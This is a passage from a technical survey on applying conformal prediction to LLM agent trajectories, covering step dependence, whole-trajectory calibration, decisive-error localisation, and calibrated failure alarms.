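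Conformal prediction can cover the causal question too, if the calibration labels come from interventions. For each calibration case, a researcher would edit the concept, re-run the decision and record whether the action changed. A prediction set for a new case would then contain the correct label, "changed" or "unchanged", with the chosen probability, without the researcher editing that case. Alkhatib and Lowry do something similar with pixels, and tests of concept importance address a related question without prediction sets. The guarantee would cover only the type of edit used in calibration. If deleting a sentence from the history and steering the activations give different answers for the same concept, each needs its own calibration.

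## How dependence between an agent's steps breaks coverage

Steps in the same trajectory depend on one another, so running split conformal prediction on them as if they were separate cases can break its coverage guarantee. People may do this anyway because labelled trajectories are scarce but each contains many steps. Ten trajectories of 50 steps, for example, give 500 labelled steps. The algorithm will run on all 500 and return a threshold that looks normal.

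Dependence between steps breaks the proof of coverage at the line that uses exchangeability to conclude that the new case's score is equally likely to take any rank. The rest of the proof concerns only sorted lists and holds for any numbers. Suppose the 500 calibration scores come from 10 trajectories of 50 steps each, and the 501st score comes from a step of a new trajectory. Each calibration score then has 49 others from its own trajectory in the list, while the new score has none. Swapping the new step with a calibration step therefore changes the joint distribution, so the ranks need not be equally likely.

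More data repairs some of the damage, but it matters a great deal whether that means more steps or more trajectories.

### Pooling steps from a few trajectories

In the extreme case, all steps of a trajectory have the same score, perhaps because some tasks are harder than others. The ten trajectories then give only ten distinct scores, each repeated 50 times. For a 95% target, the threshold is the pooled score with rank $\lceil 501 \times 0.95 \rceil = 476$. The largest score fills positions 451 to 500 of the sorted list, so it is the threshold. A new trajectory scores no higher than the largest of the ten with probability 10/11, so coverage is 90.9% instead of 95%.

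Raising the target to 99% changes nothing, because rank 496 falls in the same block of 50. Pooling the steps hides that ten trajectories are too few for this target. If each trajectory counted as one case, the required rank would be 11 in a list of ten scores, so the method would return every candidate.

Statisticians have studied this problem in other grouped data. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) gives the example of a medical database with several observations on each patient. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) consider pupils sampled from classrooms, where pupils in the same classroom may be more alike than pupils in different ones. They prove coverage for a corrected threshold that treats the group as the unit.

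Their theorem also limits how much coverage pooling can cost. Suppose there are $K$ trajectories of equal length, and the new case is a randomly chosen step of a new trajectory. The ordinary pooled threshold for a target of $1-\alpha$ is at least as high as their corrected threshold for a target of $\frac{K}{K+1}(1-\alpha)$, so

$$\text{pooled coverage} \ \ge\ \frac{K}{K+1}(1-\alpha).$$

At a 95% target, the coverage loss is at most 8.6 percentage points with 10 trajectories and 0.9 points with 100. This bound does not depend on the number of steps per trajectory.

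Average coverage is only part of the problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that coverage, measured over infinitely many new cases, varies randomly from one calibration set to another. In the pooling example, if the trajectories are independent and no two have the same score, coverage falls below 90% when all ten calibration scores lie in the lowest 90% of the score distribution. This has probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. Coverage follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. With 500 independent scores, it would follow a Beta(476, 25) distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

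The table extends the example to other sample sizes, still with a 95% target and constant scores within each trajectory.

| Trajectories | Steps in each | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10/11 ≈ 90.9% | 35% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 10/11 ≈ 90.9% | 35% |
| 20 | 50 | 20/21 ≈ 95.2% | 12% |
| 50 | 50 | 48/51 ≈ 94.1% | 11% |
| 100 | 50 | 96/101 ≈ 95.0% | 2% |
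| 500 | 1 | 476/501 ≈ 95.0% | below 0.01% |

Taking a hundred times as many steps from the same ten trajectories makes no difference, while adding trajectories reduces both problems. Average coverage can mislead, as the row with 20 trajectories shows. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes about 1,000 calibration points as enough for most purposes. Twenty trajectories of 50 steps each provide that many, and average coverage is on target, but one calibration set in eight gives coverage below 90%.

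Real steps are less alike than in this example. Let $r$ be the correlation between two steps of a trajectory in whether their scores fall below a given threshold. The share of $KT$ pooled steps below that threshold then varies as much as it would among

$$\frac{KT}{1+(T-1)r}$$

independent steps. With $r = 0.1$, the 500 steps are worth about 85 independent ones. An endless supply of steps from the same ten trajectories would be worth $K/r = 100$.

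### Drift within a trajectory

The bound on pooling applies to a randomly chosen step. Coverage at a particular point in the trajectory can be much worse, because late steps have a longer history than early ones and the agent may already have made a mistake. Lee and colleagues' theorem also requires the observations within each group to be exchangeable, which may be reasonable for pupils in a classroom but is not for an agent's ordered steps.

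Suppose that scores for the first 40 steps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and scores for the last 10 between 0.5 and 1. With a 90% target and a very large calibration set, the pooled threshold is 0.75. Prediction sets then contain the right answer at every early step but at only half of the late ones. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, and more data of the same kind would not reduce the gap between early and late steps.

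Calibrating on the early steps of a trajectory and predicting its later ones would be even worse, because the threshold would never exceed 0.5. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) reports a similar failure on a real time series, where the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows how strong drift can be in language-model agents, in experiments that measure the accuracy of stated confidence rather than the coverage of prediction sets. At each step of an ALFWorld task, the agent stated its probability of eventual success. With Qwen3.5-9B, the stated probabilities were on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over steps 41 to 50. Part of this change occurs because successful attempts tend to finish early, so those that reach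 step 41 are mostly failures.

A single correction for all steps did not remove the drift. On a question-answering task, adjusting the stated probabilities with one function fitted to the pooled steps reduced the pooled calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A pooled conformal threshold is also a single correction for all steps, so we have reason to expect the same pattern in coverage.

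Trajectory length adds another distortion, because long trajectories contribute more steps to the pool. With Llama-3.1-8B, 31.7% of ALFWorld attempts succeeded, but only 11.0% of the pooled steps belonged to successful attempts. Always answering "this attempt will fail" would therefore reach 89% pooled coverage without ever recognising a success, although it would be right for only 68% of attempts. Giving each trajectory the same total weight removes this distortion, but collecting more trajectories with the same mix of lengths does not.

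### Scores with memory

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, define a score with memory $L$ as one computed from the current data point and the $L$ points before it. They note that memory worsens the violation of exchangeability in time series.

Memory can break exchangeability even when the underlying data are independent. Let $W_0, W_1, W_2, W_3$ be independent draws from one continuous distribution, and let the score at step $i$ be $S_i = W_i + W_{i-1}$. If we calibrate on $S_1$ and $S_2$ with a target coverage of 2/3, the threshold is the larger of the two. If the scores were exchangeable, $S_3$ would exceed this threshold with probability 1/3.

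The actual probability depends on two differences, $A = W_3 - W_1$ and $B = W_2 - W_0$, which are independent and have the same distribution, symmetric around zero. $S_3$ exceeds $S_2$ when $A > 0$, and it exceeds $S_1$ when $A + B > 0$. Both hold if $A$ and $B$ are positive, which has probability 1/4. They also hold if $A$ is positive, $B$ is negative and $A$ is larger in absolute value, which has probability 1/8. The miss rate is therefore 3/8, and coverage is 62.5% instead of 66.7%.

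With a memory this short, the loss shrinks as the sequence grows, because only the latest calibration score shares any data with the new one. This is less reassuring for an agent built on a language model, because a scorer that reads the whole transcript has a memory as long as the trajectory, so every score depends on the same opening steps.

An agent's memory does not break coverage if the calibration cases come from different, exchangeable trajectories. To calibrate for the fifth step, for example, one can treat the first five steps of each trajectory as a single case. Because the trajectories are exchangeable, these cases and their scores are too, however the score uses the history. But each trajectory then supplies only one calibration case for that step.

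Dependence between steps also matters when separating training data from calibration data. Barber and Pananjady point out that when a score is trained on the first part of a time series, it may depend strongly on the first calibration points that follow. Randomly splitting an agent's pooled steps can easily cause the same problem. A probe could train on steps 12 and 14 of the paper-roll attempt and then calibrate on step 13, which resembles both. The threshold would then be too low for new trajectories, much as if the probe had been calibrated on its own training steps. Splitting by trajectory avoids this.

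### Measured coverage in a navigation agent

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) measured the coverage of pooled calibration for agents that follow written directions through indoor scenes. At each step, the agent moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops, and the benchmark supplies the right choice. The prediction sets contain possible next actions rather than explanations, but the calibration problem is the same as for any label attached to single steps.

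The table gives the average share of steps in a trajectory at which the set contained the right action. DUET and HAMT are navigation models, and R2R and REVERIE are benchmarks. The nonconformity score is 1 minus the model's probability for the action.

| Target | DUET, R2R | HAMT, R2R | DUET, REVERIE | HAMT, REVERIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4% | 88.3% | 87.1% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 69.2% | 83.4% |
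| 70% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 52.1% | 71.8% |

Coverage misses the target in three of the four columns. Feliren and colleagues write that pooled calibration falls short in every case, but their results for HAMT on REVERIE meet all three targets.

The paper attributes the shortfall in coverage to calibrating on dependent steps. However, the calibration episodes took place in buildings where the models had also trained, while the test episodes took place in new buildings. This difference alone could produce most of the shortfall. With 100 or more calibration episodes of similar length, pooling their steps would lower coverage by at most about one percentage point, whereas DUET's coverage on R2R fell 5 to 9 points short of the target.

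The results at the 70% target also suggest that the model was less accurate in unfamiliar buildings. Feliren and colleagues used another score, which is always zero for the model's first choice. With this score, the sets for DUET on R2R contained only the first choice. This can happen only if the first choice was right on at least 70% of the pooled calibration steps. In the new buildings, it was right on 62.1% of steps, averaged by episode. The two figures weight long episodes differently, however, which could explain the gap.

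Their own method, which calibrates on whole episodes, also lost coverage in new buildings. When calibration and test episodes came from the same set, its coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. They do not report the pooled method's coverage on episodes from the same set, which would have separated the effect of dependence from the effect of new buildings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pooled calibration can miss its target in practice, but weak evidence that dependence was the cause.

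### Many claims at once

A ten-step trajectory comes with ten claims. Even if every step had exactly 90% coverage, the chance that at least one claim is wrong would depend on how often errors at different steps occur together.

- If the errors always occur together, the chance is 10%. One trajectory in ten is wrong at every step, and the others are right throughout.
- If the errors are independent, it is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%.
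- If no two errors ever occur in the same trajectory, the ten chances of 10% add up to 100%.

The worst case can arise in a natural task. Suppose every failed trajectory has ten steps, exactly one of which is decisive, and each step is labeled "decisive" or "not decisive". A method that returns only "not decisive" at every step covers the correct label for 90% of steps but misses the decisive error in every trajectory.

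*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) explains when the coverage rates can be multiplied. If each step's error rate is at most 10% *among trajectories with no earlier error*, the chance that all ten sets are right is at least $0.9^{10}$. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this condition. In the example with one decisive error, the tenth set is certain to be wrong if the first nine are right.

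In practice, errors at different steps often occur together. This dependence makes pooled steps less informative, but it also lowers the chance that at least one of many simultaneous claims is wrong. Li tested a security pipeline that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Across two datasets and six language models, the correlation between errors at the two stages averaged 0.30. If each stage has a 10% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 16.3% with that correlation, compared with 19% if the errors are independent.

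*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) found a similar pattern in a pipeline that finds names in a text, links them to database entries and assigns them types. With each stage calibrated at 90%, all three scores fell below their thresholds for 86.5% of the texts, compared with the 72.9% expected if the stages were independent. When Kotte divided the texts by how confident the first stage was, all the misses were in the least confident fifth. The paper defines the scores using the model's own top answers instead of the correct ones, so these figures measure how often the thresholds hold together, not how often the answers are correct. With six synthetic stages, all the scores fell below their thresholds about 53% of the time, as independence predicts.

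The ALFWorld experiments with Qwen3.5-9B measured real outcomes over longer runs. A step counted as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining route to the goal, as computed by a planner built into the simulation. Over 20 steps, multiplying the steps' individual success rates gave a 49% chance of no wrong step, while the true figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the true figure was 27%. These products imply that a typical step was correct about 96% of the time.

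A larger calibration set makes each step's coverage more precise but does not solve this problem. For all the claims to hold at once, one has to require higher coverage at each step or calibrate directly on the event that every step is right.

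## Calibrating on whole trajectories

The coverage theorem allows the steps within a trajectory to depend on each other if each trajectory counts as one case. The theorem compares one number per case and assumes nothing about what lies inside a case. Conformal prediction works for photographs, whose neighbouring pixels depend heavily on each other, because each whole photograph is one case. Likewise, an agent may remember everything, repeat its mistakes and drift as its history grows. If separate trajectories are exchangeable and one fixed rule turns each of them into a single score, the guarantee holds with no correction for dependence.

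Calibrating on whole trajectories leaves fewer calibration cases and requires a single score that produces a useful explanation when thresholded. Feng and colleagues construct such scores for the decisive error.

### From step scores to a set of steps

Feng and colleagues use a language model to score each step of a failed trajectory by how likely it is to contain the decisive error. They compare five ways of turning these scores into a prediction set. They prefer contiguous sets, which are unbroken runs of steps, because a person can read the run from start to finish and a system can restart from the run's first step.

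For example, a five-step trajectory might have scores 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, with the decisive error at step 3. Vanilla conformal prediction ignores the order of the steps. Its nonconformity score is 1 minus the step's score, which gives 0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.8, the set contains steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, which leaves a gap at step 2.

The tree method adapts CRSVP, an algorithm for classification with nested categories. The steps are the leaves of a binary tree, and each higher node stands for a longer run of steps. The method starts at the step with the highest score and climbs until a node's score passes the threshold. It then chooses at random between that node and the one below it. For example, if the node above step 3 contains steps 1 to 3 and the next node up contains all five steps, the method can return step 3, steps 1 to 3, or all five steps, but never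 just steps 3 and 4.

Left filtration removes steps from the start of a trajectory and returns the remaining suffix. It scores a run of steps by adding up the scores of its steps and dividing by the length of the whole trajectory. Right filtration does the same from the end and returns a prefix. By convention, the whole trajectory has a score of infinity.

| Suffix | Score | Prefix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
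| 5 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 4–5 | 0.10 | 1–2 | 0.06 |
| 3–5 | 0.24 | 1–3 | 0.20 |
| 2–5 | 0.26 | 1–4 | 0.26 |
| 1–5 | ∞ | 1–5 | ∞ |

Each method returns the longest run that scores no more than its threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, left filtration returns steps 3 to 5 and right filtration returns steps 1 to 3.

Two-way filtration returns the overlap of the two runs, which at a threshold of 0.25 is step 3 alone. However, its threshold is often higher, because it is set using the larger of the two scores in each calibration case. At 0.27, the overlap is steps 2 to 4. If the overlap is empty, Feng and colleagues suggest returning the single most likely step.

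Because of the convention about infinity, left filtration can never return step 1 unless the threshold is infinite, so it misses every error there. Right filtration likewise misses every error at the last step.

### Why left filtration covers the error

Let $g(j)$ be the score of the suffix that starts at step $j$, and let $j^*$ be the decisive error. For a threshold $q$, left filtration returns the longest suffix with $g(j) \le q$. Define the trajectory's nonconformity score as

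$$S = \min_{j \le j^*} g(j).$$

A suffix contains $j^*$ exactly when it starts at or before $j^*$. If $S \le q$, at least one such suffix passes the threshold, and the longest suffix that passes is at least as long, so it also contains $j^*$. If $S > q$, no suffix containing $j^*$ passes, so the returned set does not contain $j^*$. The set therefore contains the decisive error if and only if $S \le q$.

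The same rule computes $S$ for every labelled trajectory, so the usual rank argument applies with trajectories as the cases. If $q$ is the threshold from calibration and no scores tie, then

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{the set contains } j^*) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

When step scores are never negative, longer suffixes never score lower, so $S$ is $g(j^*)$, which is 0.24 in the example. Right filtration has a mirror-image proof, and two-way filtration uses the larger of the left and right scores.

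### How much of the trajectory remains

Feng and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic failures and on the 184 human-annotated failures in Who&When, the benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They made the synthetic failures by running two multi-agent systems, MACNET and DyLAN, on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8k. They picked a random step in a run, told the agent to make a mistake there, and kept the run if it failed, which gave 1,200 failed trajectories for each combination of dataset and system. They labelled the chosen step as the decisive error, although a run could have failed for another reason.

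Average coverage matched the theory over 1,000 random splits of the MATH failures into calibration and test halves. It met the target for every method, and the tree method exceeded it at low targets. A random split makes the two halves exchangeable by construction, so the result confirms that the algebra and code are right but doesn't show that future failures will resemble the calibration set.

The size of the sets matters more in practice. The removal rate is the average share of a trajectory that the set leaves out. The table gives removal rates at 80% coverage, using MACNET for the synthetic data. The prompted scorer is gpt-4o-mini with a simple instruction, and the fine-tuned scorer is Qwen3-1.7B, a small model trained on synthetic failures. Who&When is too small to fine-tune on.

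| Method | Who&When, prompted | GSM8k with early errors, prompted | GSM8k with early errors, fine-tuned | MATH, prompted | MATH, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 20% | 24% | 82% | 20% | 62% |
| Tree | 21% | 54% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Left filtration | 12% | 24% | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| Right filtration | 31% | 71% | 63% | 20% | 20% |
| Two-way filtration | 19% | 22% | 20% | 15% | 19% |

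On the human-annotated failures, the best contiguous method removes 31% of the trajectory. Someone debugging a 30-step failure would still have about 21 steps to read, and those steps would not include the decisive error one time in five.

The prompted scorer is a large part of the problem. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a decisive step above some other step, was 0.519 on the mathematics problems, where guessing gives 0.5. At 80% coverage, vanilla sets built on random scores would remove about 20% of the trajectory, and the actual vanilla sets removed about the same share on Who&When. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 0.762, and the vanilla sets became much smaller.

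Filtration hardly improved with the better scorer. Feng and colleagues see this as a strength of filtration because it means simple scorers are good enough, but the definitions suggest a less favourable explanation.

### What filtration does with a perfect scorer

Suppose all trajectories have ten steps, and the scorer gives the decisive error a score of 1 and every other step 0. Every suffix containing the error, except the whole trajectory, then scores 1/10. If fewer than about 20% of errors occur at step 1, the threshold for 80% coverage is also 1/10. In a new trajectory, the suffix from step 2 to step 10 scores at most 1/10, so left filtration returns it, removing only one of the ten steps even though the scorer is perfect.

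Two-way filtration would return steps 2 to 9, if errors at the two ends are rare enough. Vanilla conformal prediction would return only the decisive error, because that step has a nonconformity score of 0 and all the others have 1. The tree method would also return only that step.

The example contains many ties, but breaking them does not fix filtration. Suppose every wrong step gets the same tiny positive score. A suffix containing the error then scores slightly more the longer it is, and calibration finds the length that contains 80% of past errors. The threshold has to be high enough to admit the decisive error, so whenever left filtration covers the error, the suffix keeps growing until it reaches that length. A scorer that gave every step an identical score would produce suffixes of the same length.

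This derivation implies that if errors are spread evenly and filtration uses only their usual position, all three filtration methods should remove about 20% of the trajectory at 80% coverage. In the MATH data, where the sabotaged steps were chosen at random, they removed 19%, 20% and 19% with MACNET and the fine-tuned scorer. The match is weaker with DyLAN, where they removed 18%, 27% and 29%. Real scorers are neither perfect nor constant, and errors in the failed runs may not be spread quite evenly.

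A comparison with a fixed rule that ignores the text would settle the matter. The rule could be "return the first 70% of the trajectory", with the percentage set by calibration. Feng and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They do recommend choosing the filtration method based on where errors usually fall, and on this account most of the benefit comes from that choice. Right filtration does best on Who&When because errors there tend to come early.

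A contiguous set of steps can make better use of a good scorer. One could define a trajectory's nonconformity score as the distance between the decisive error and the step with the highest score. If calibration gives a threshold of two steps, the set is the top step and two steps on either side. The usual proof applies. A perfect scorer would give a set of one step, while a poor one would give very wide sets. On the hand-built system in Who&When, whose failures run from 5 to 130 steps, the best method using GPT-4o came within five steps of the annotated error only 43% of the time. Covering 80% would need a much wider window, at least with that model.

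### Rolling back to the start of the set

Feng and colleagues also used the sets to repair failures automatically. They returned the system to the first step in the set, showed it the failed attempt, told it to avoid the same mistakes and let it continue. They compared restarting from the first step of left filtration and vanilla sets, both at 80% coverage, with restarting from the single step that the scorer rated most likely. Each test used 100 MACNET failures on GSM8k.

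| Where errors mostly fall | Most likely step | Vanilla | Left filtration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 73% | 77% |
| Middle | 67% | 59% | 68% |
| Late | 71% | 70% | 75% |

The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded after the restart. Left filtration's gains over the most likely step are 1, 1 and 4 percentage points. The reported standard deviations are 4 or 5 points, so these gains are too small to count as evidence of an improvement.

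When errors came early, restarting also meant redoing most of the steps, 90% with left filtration and 83% with the most likely step. The reported spread in the 90% figure was zero to two decimal places, as expected if left filtration returns nearly the same fraction of every trajectory. The three methods do not include repeating the entire task with the failed attempt in view, which would have been a natural comparison.

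Right filtration removed the most on Who&When, but it can't help with rollbacks. It returns a prefix, so the first step in its set is always the first step of the task, and rolling back to that step would restart every task.

The prompted scorers are also difficult to use on a live system because their prompts include the correct final answer. That is reasonable for debugging on a benchmark, but an agent that already had the answer would not need to retry the task. The coverage guarantee also applies only to the error in the original trajectory, not to what the agent does after the restart.

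Feng and colleagues presented the work at an ICML 2026 workshop on uncertainty in agentic systems. The abstract in the conference listing differs from the longer paper's only in wording.

### How reliable the annotated steps are

Three experts divided the Who&When failures among themselves. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those together, and each then checked some of another's work. Most labels that an expert felt sure about therefore started as one person's judgment. The annotation took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure.

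The definition also leaves room for disagreement. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* calls a mistake decisive if the task would succeed once someone replaced that action with a correct one and adjusted the later actions "to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Under a literal reading, the first mistake in a trajectory always qualifies, even if the agents later noticed it and recovered. Feng and colleagues look for the earliest error from which the agents cannot recover, which may come later.

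*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether most failures have a single decisive step. Three experts independently judged every step of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as causing the failure, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames a different step from one who would accept starting with code.

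These figures probably overstate the problem for Who&When, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Two people may disagree about minor mistakes and still agree on the worst one. Agreement is higher in studies where annotators mark a single step. For the decisive step, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 before discussion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For coding agents, *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, on a similar scale.

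*TrajAudit* also tested the labels by having annotators correct the blamed step and leave everything before it unchanged. The results suggest that the step was on a causal path to the failure, but not that it was the only cause. This is much better evidence than agreement between readers, who can make the same mistake.

Conformal prediction can accommodate several right answers. If a trajectory's score is the largest nonconformity score among the steps that any annotator marked, vanilla sets contain every marked step with the chosen probability. If it is the smallest score, they contain at least one marked step with that probability. This weaker guarantee gives smaller sets and may be enough for someone who just needs a place to start debugging. Feng and colleagues instead calibrate on one label per failure, which guarantees coverage of the step that the same annotation process would have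 picked. Random disagreement between annotators then widens the sets, as label noise generally does.

### Covering every step at once

Some explanations include a claim at every step, such as which concepts hold or whether the agent is on track. The decisive-error guarantee doesn't help with these, but each whole trajectory can still serve as one calibration case.

The simplest approach divides the permitted error among the steps. For trajectories of $T$ steps, calibrate step 1 on the first steps of the calibration trajectories, step 2 on the second steps, and so on, each with a miscoverage level of $\alpha/T$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

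$$\mathbb{P}(\text{some set misses}) \le T \cdot \frac{\alpha}{T} = \alpha,$$

however strongly the steps depend on each other. Covering all of ten steps with 90% probability means 99% coverage at each step, which takes at least 99 calibration trajectories. A hundred steps would take at least 999.

This wastes some of the error allowance when misses tend to occur together. In Li's two-stage security pipeline, sets with a 90% joint target covered both stages 92.7% of the time on average. Li tried to recover the unused allowance by estimating how often the stages fail together. The bound on joint failure became 13.7% tighter when one audit had access to both stages, but the average gain was 0.6% when the audit had only separate certificates for the stages and a limit on their overlap.

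If a single calibration set contains the scores for every step, one can calibrate on their maximum. Let $S_{i,t}$ be the score of the right answer at step $t$ of trajectory $i$, and let

$$M_i = \max_t S_{i,t}.$$

The trajectories are exchangeable, so their maxima are too. The method calibrates one threshold $\hat q$ on $M_1, \dots, M_n$ and uses it at every step. All the sets contain the right answer exactly when the new trajectory's maximum is at most $\hat q$, which happens with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Kotte uses this construction for language pipelines. Coverage of 90% requires at least nine calibration trajectories, regardless of their length, and the lengths may differ.

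The maximum also adapts to dependence between the steps' scores without requiring an estimate of it. Suppose all ten steps have the same distribution of scores. If the scores are independent, the threshold allows a miss rate of about 1.05% at each step, slightly more than the 1% from dividing the 10% equally among the steps. If all the scores in a trajectory are identical, it allows the full 10% at each step.

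Using the same threshold at every step is a weakness. If right answers score below 0.2 at nine steps but reach 0.9 at the tenth, the threshold will be near 0.9 at every step, and the sets for the nine easy steps will be needlessly large. Rescaling each step's scores before taking the maximum avoids this, but learning the scales requires some separate data.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) calibrates a language model that a robot uses to follow instructions. Each calibration case is a whole mission with its correct plan, and its score is the model's largest error on any decision in the mission. A single threshold determines the robot's set of candidate actions at each decision.

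### Alarms calibrated on whole runs

Robotics researchers use the same idea to decide when an internal failure score should raise an alarm. *SAFE* (2025) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A small network takes the model's internal features and outputs a failure score at every step. An alarm is therefore a simple claim that the model's internal state looks like that of a failing robot.

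The threshold varies over time and forms what statisticians call a functional conformal band. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes how to build one from successful runs. Part of the calibration data, 30% in that paper, gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each step. A scale $w_t$ allows for scores that vary more at some steps than at others. Each remaining calibration run $j$ then contributes its largest scaled deviation,

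$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{w_t}.$$

If $\hat q$ is the conformal threshold for these deviations, the alarm sounds at the first step where $s_t$ exceeds $\mu_t + \hat q\, w_t$. A new successful run triggers an alarm only if its largest deviation exceeds $\hat q$, so the probability of a false alarm anywhere in the run is at most $\alpha$, however many steps the run has. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the plain maximum simple but conservative and recommends a band because it is tighter.

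This guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects any failures. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), which monitors language-model agents, 25 of 48 experimental runs with a 10% false-alarm limit raised no alert on any test trajectory, including all 12 runs on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. The monitor sorted trajectories into a few risk states, and successful ones reached the riskiest state so often that flagging it would have exceeded the limit. The best reported result was on $\tau^2$-Bench, where one setting caught 83.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

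Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, look for thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate below one limit and the share of failures caught before they happen above another. With high probability over the calibration data, every threshold they accept satisfies both conditions. This is stronger than the usual conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. In their experiments, both targets held in every run in which the procedure certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for the competing methods. The gap is partly due to the methods' design, since a threshold that is right only on average will miss its target in some runs.

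### When one task supplies many trajectories

Trajectories can depend on each other too. Researchers often run an agent many times on the same few tasks, and attempts at one task share its difficulty, objects and instructions. Whether this matters depends on where the agent will be used next.

If the agent will repeat a task from the calibration set, earlier attempts at that task can serve as calibration cases, provided the agent does not learn between attempts. If the agent will face a new task, each task counts as one calibration case, however many attempts it includes. Twenty tasks with ten attempts each therefore give 200 trajectories but only 20 exchangeable cases, which is enough for a 95% guarantee on a new task but not for 99%.

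One valid procedure is to pick one attempt at random from each task and calibrate on those. This discards most of the data, and the threshold depends on which attempts were picked. Lee, Barber and Willett developed a corrected threshold for grouped data that uses every attempt. It requires the attempts within each group to be exchangeable, which is true of independent attempts at one task but not of ordered steps. To cover all of, say, five attempts at a new task, one can calibrate on the maximum score over five attempts at each calibration task.

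Robot studies routinely calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* acknowledges that exchangeability then holds only approximately, and *FailureSpot* (2026) also sets its band with successful runs of seen tasks. In one of *SAFE*'s simulations, seven of the ten tasks were seen. The lowest false-alarm rate that calibrating on all seven could guarantee for a new task would be 1/8, or 12.5%, unless the monitor never raised an alarm. But *SAFE* also trained its failure detector on those seven tasks, so their scores may be better than scores on new tasks would be. A guarantee for new tasks would require a third group of tasks, used only for calibration.

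Podolinsky and colleagues found that their false-alarm bound held in all certified runs on familiar tasks, but in only 40% to 86% of them on unseen tasks. For the competing methods, the bound held in 0% to 21% on unseen tasks. Their simulations included 228 distinct tasks, which would be enough to calibrate at ordinary error rates with each task as one unit.

Who&When has a similar structure. Its 184 failures come from 127 systems, one built by hand and 126 generated automatically for a single question each. If each generated system supplied one failure, the other 58 come from the hand-built system, whose trajectories are much longer. A random split puts failures from that system in both the calibration and test halves, so good coverage on Who&When is weak evidence of good coverage on a system absent from the calibration data.

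## Calibrating labels for each step's internal state

Locating the decisive error identifies one bad step in a failed attempt, while the final outcome shows only whether the whole attempt succeeded. The paper-roll agent searched sensibly for several steps before it turned to the drawer, but the label "failed" doesn't show this. Kaur and colleagues point out that an agent may also complete a task in ten steps of which six were suboptimal or irrelevant. They therefore label every step as successful or failing, with a bound on how often the labels are wrong, and then look for the same distinction in the language model's activations.

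### A reward for each step

ALFWorld gives the agent a single reward when an attempt ends. To get a reward for step $t$, Kaur and colleagues follow Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*. They stop the attempt after step $t$, let the agent continue from there to the end $N$ times, and average the final rewards:

$$r_t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(\tau_t, e^{(i)}\big).$$

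Here $\tau_t$ is the trajectory up to step $t$ and $e^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th continuation. Before the last step, $r_t$ is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples that approximates an exact expected value. At the last step, $r_t$ is the actual final reward. ALFWorld's final reward is 0 or 1, so with the five continuations that Xiong and colleagues used, $r_t$ can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, gives partial credit for sub-goals, so $r_t$ can take more values.

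The reward measures the agent's prospects after a step, which can differ from the quality of the step. Once the paper-roll agent has committed to the drawer, even a sensible next action may have a reward near zero, because the agent rarely recovers. On a very hard task, every step may have a low reward even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

Xiong and colleagues, who used the rewards to train agents, largely avoided this problem by comparing two actions taken from the same history, one by an expert and one by the agent. In ALFWorld, they counted the agent's action as a mistake if its reward was more than 0.5 below the expert's and the attempt also ended worse. Task difficulty and earlier errors affect both rewards alike, so their effects mostly cancel out in the comparison. Kaur and colleagues use the level of the reward instead of a difference, so these effects do not cancel out.

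### Two p-values and two cut-offs

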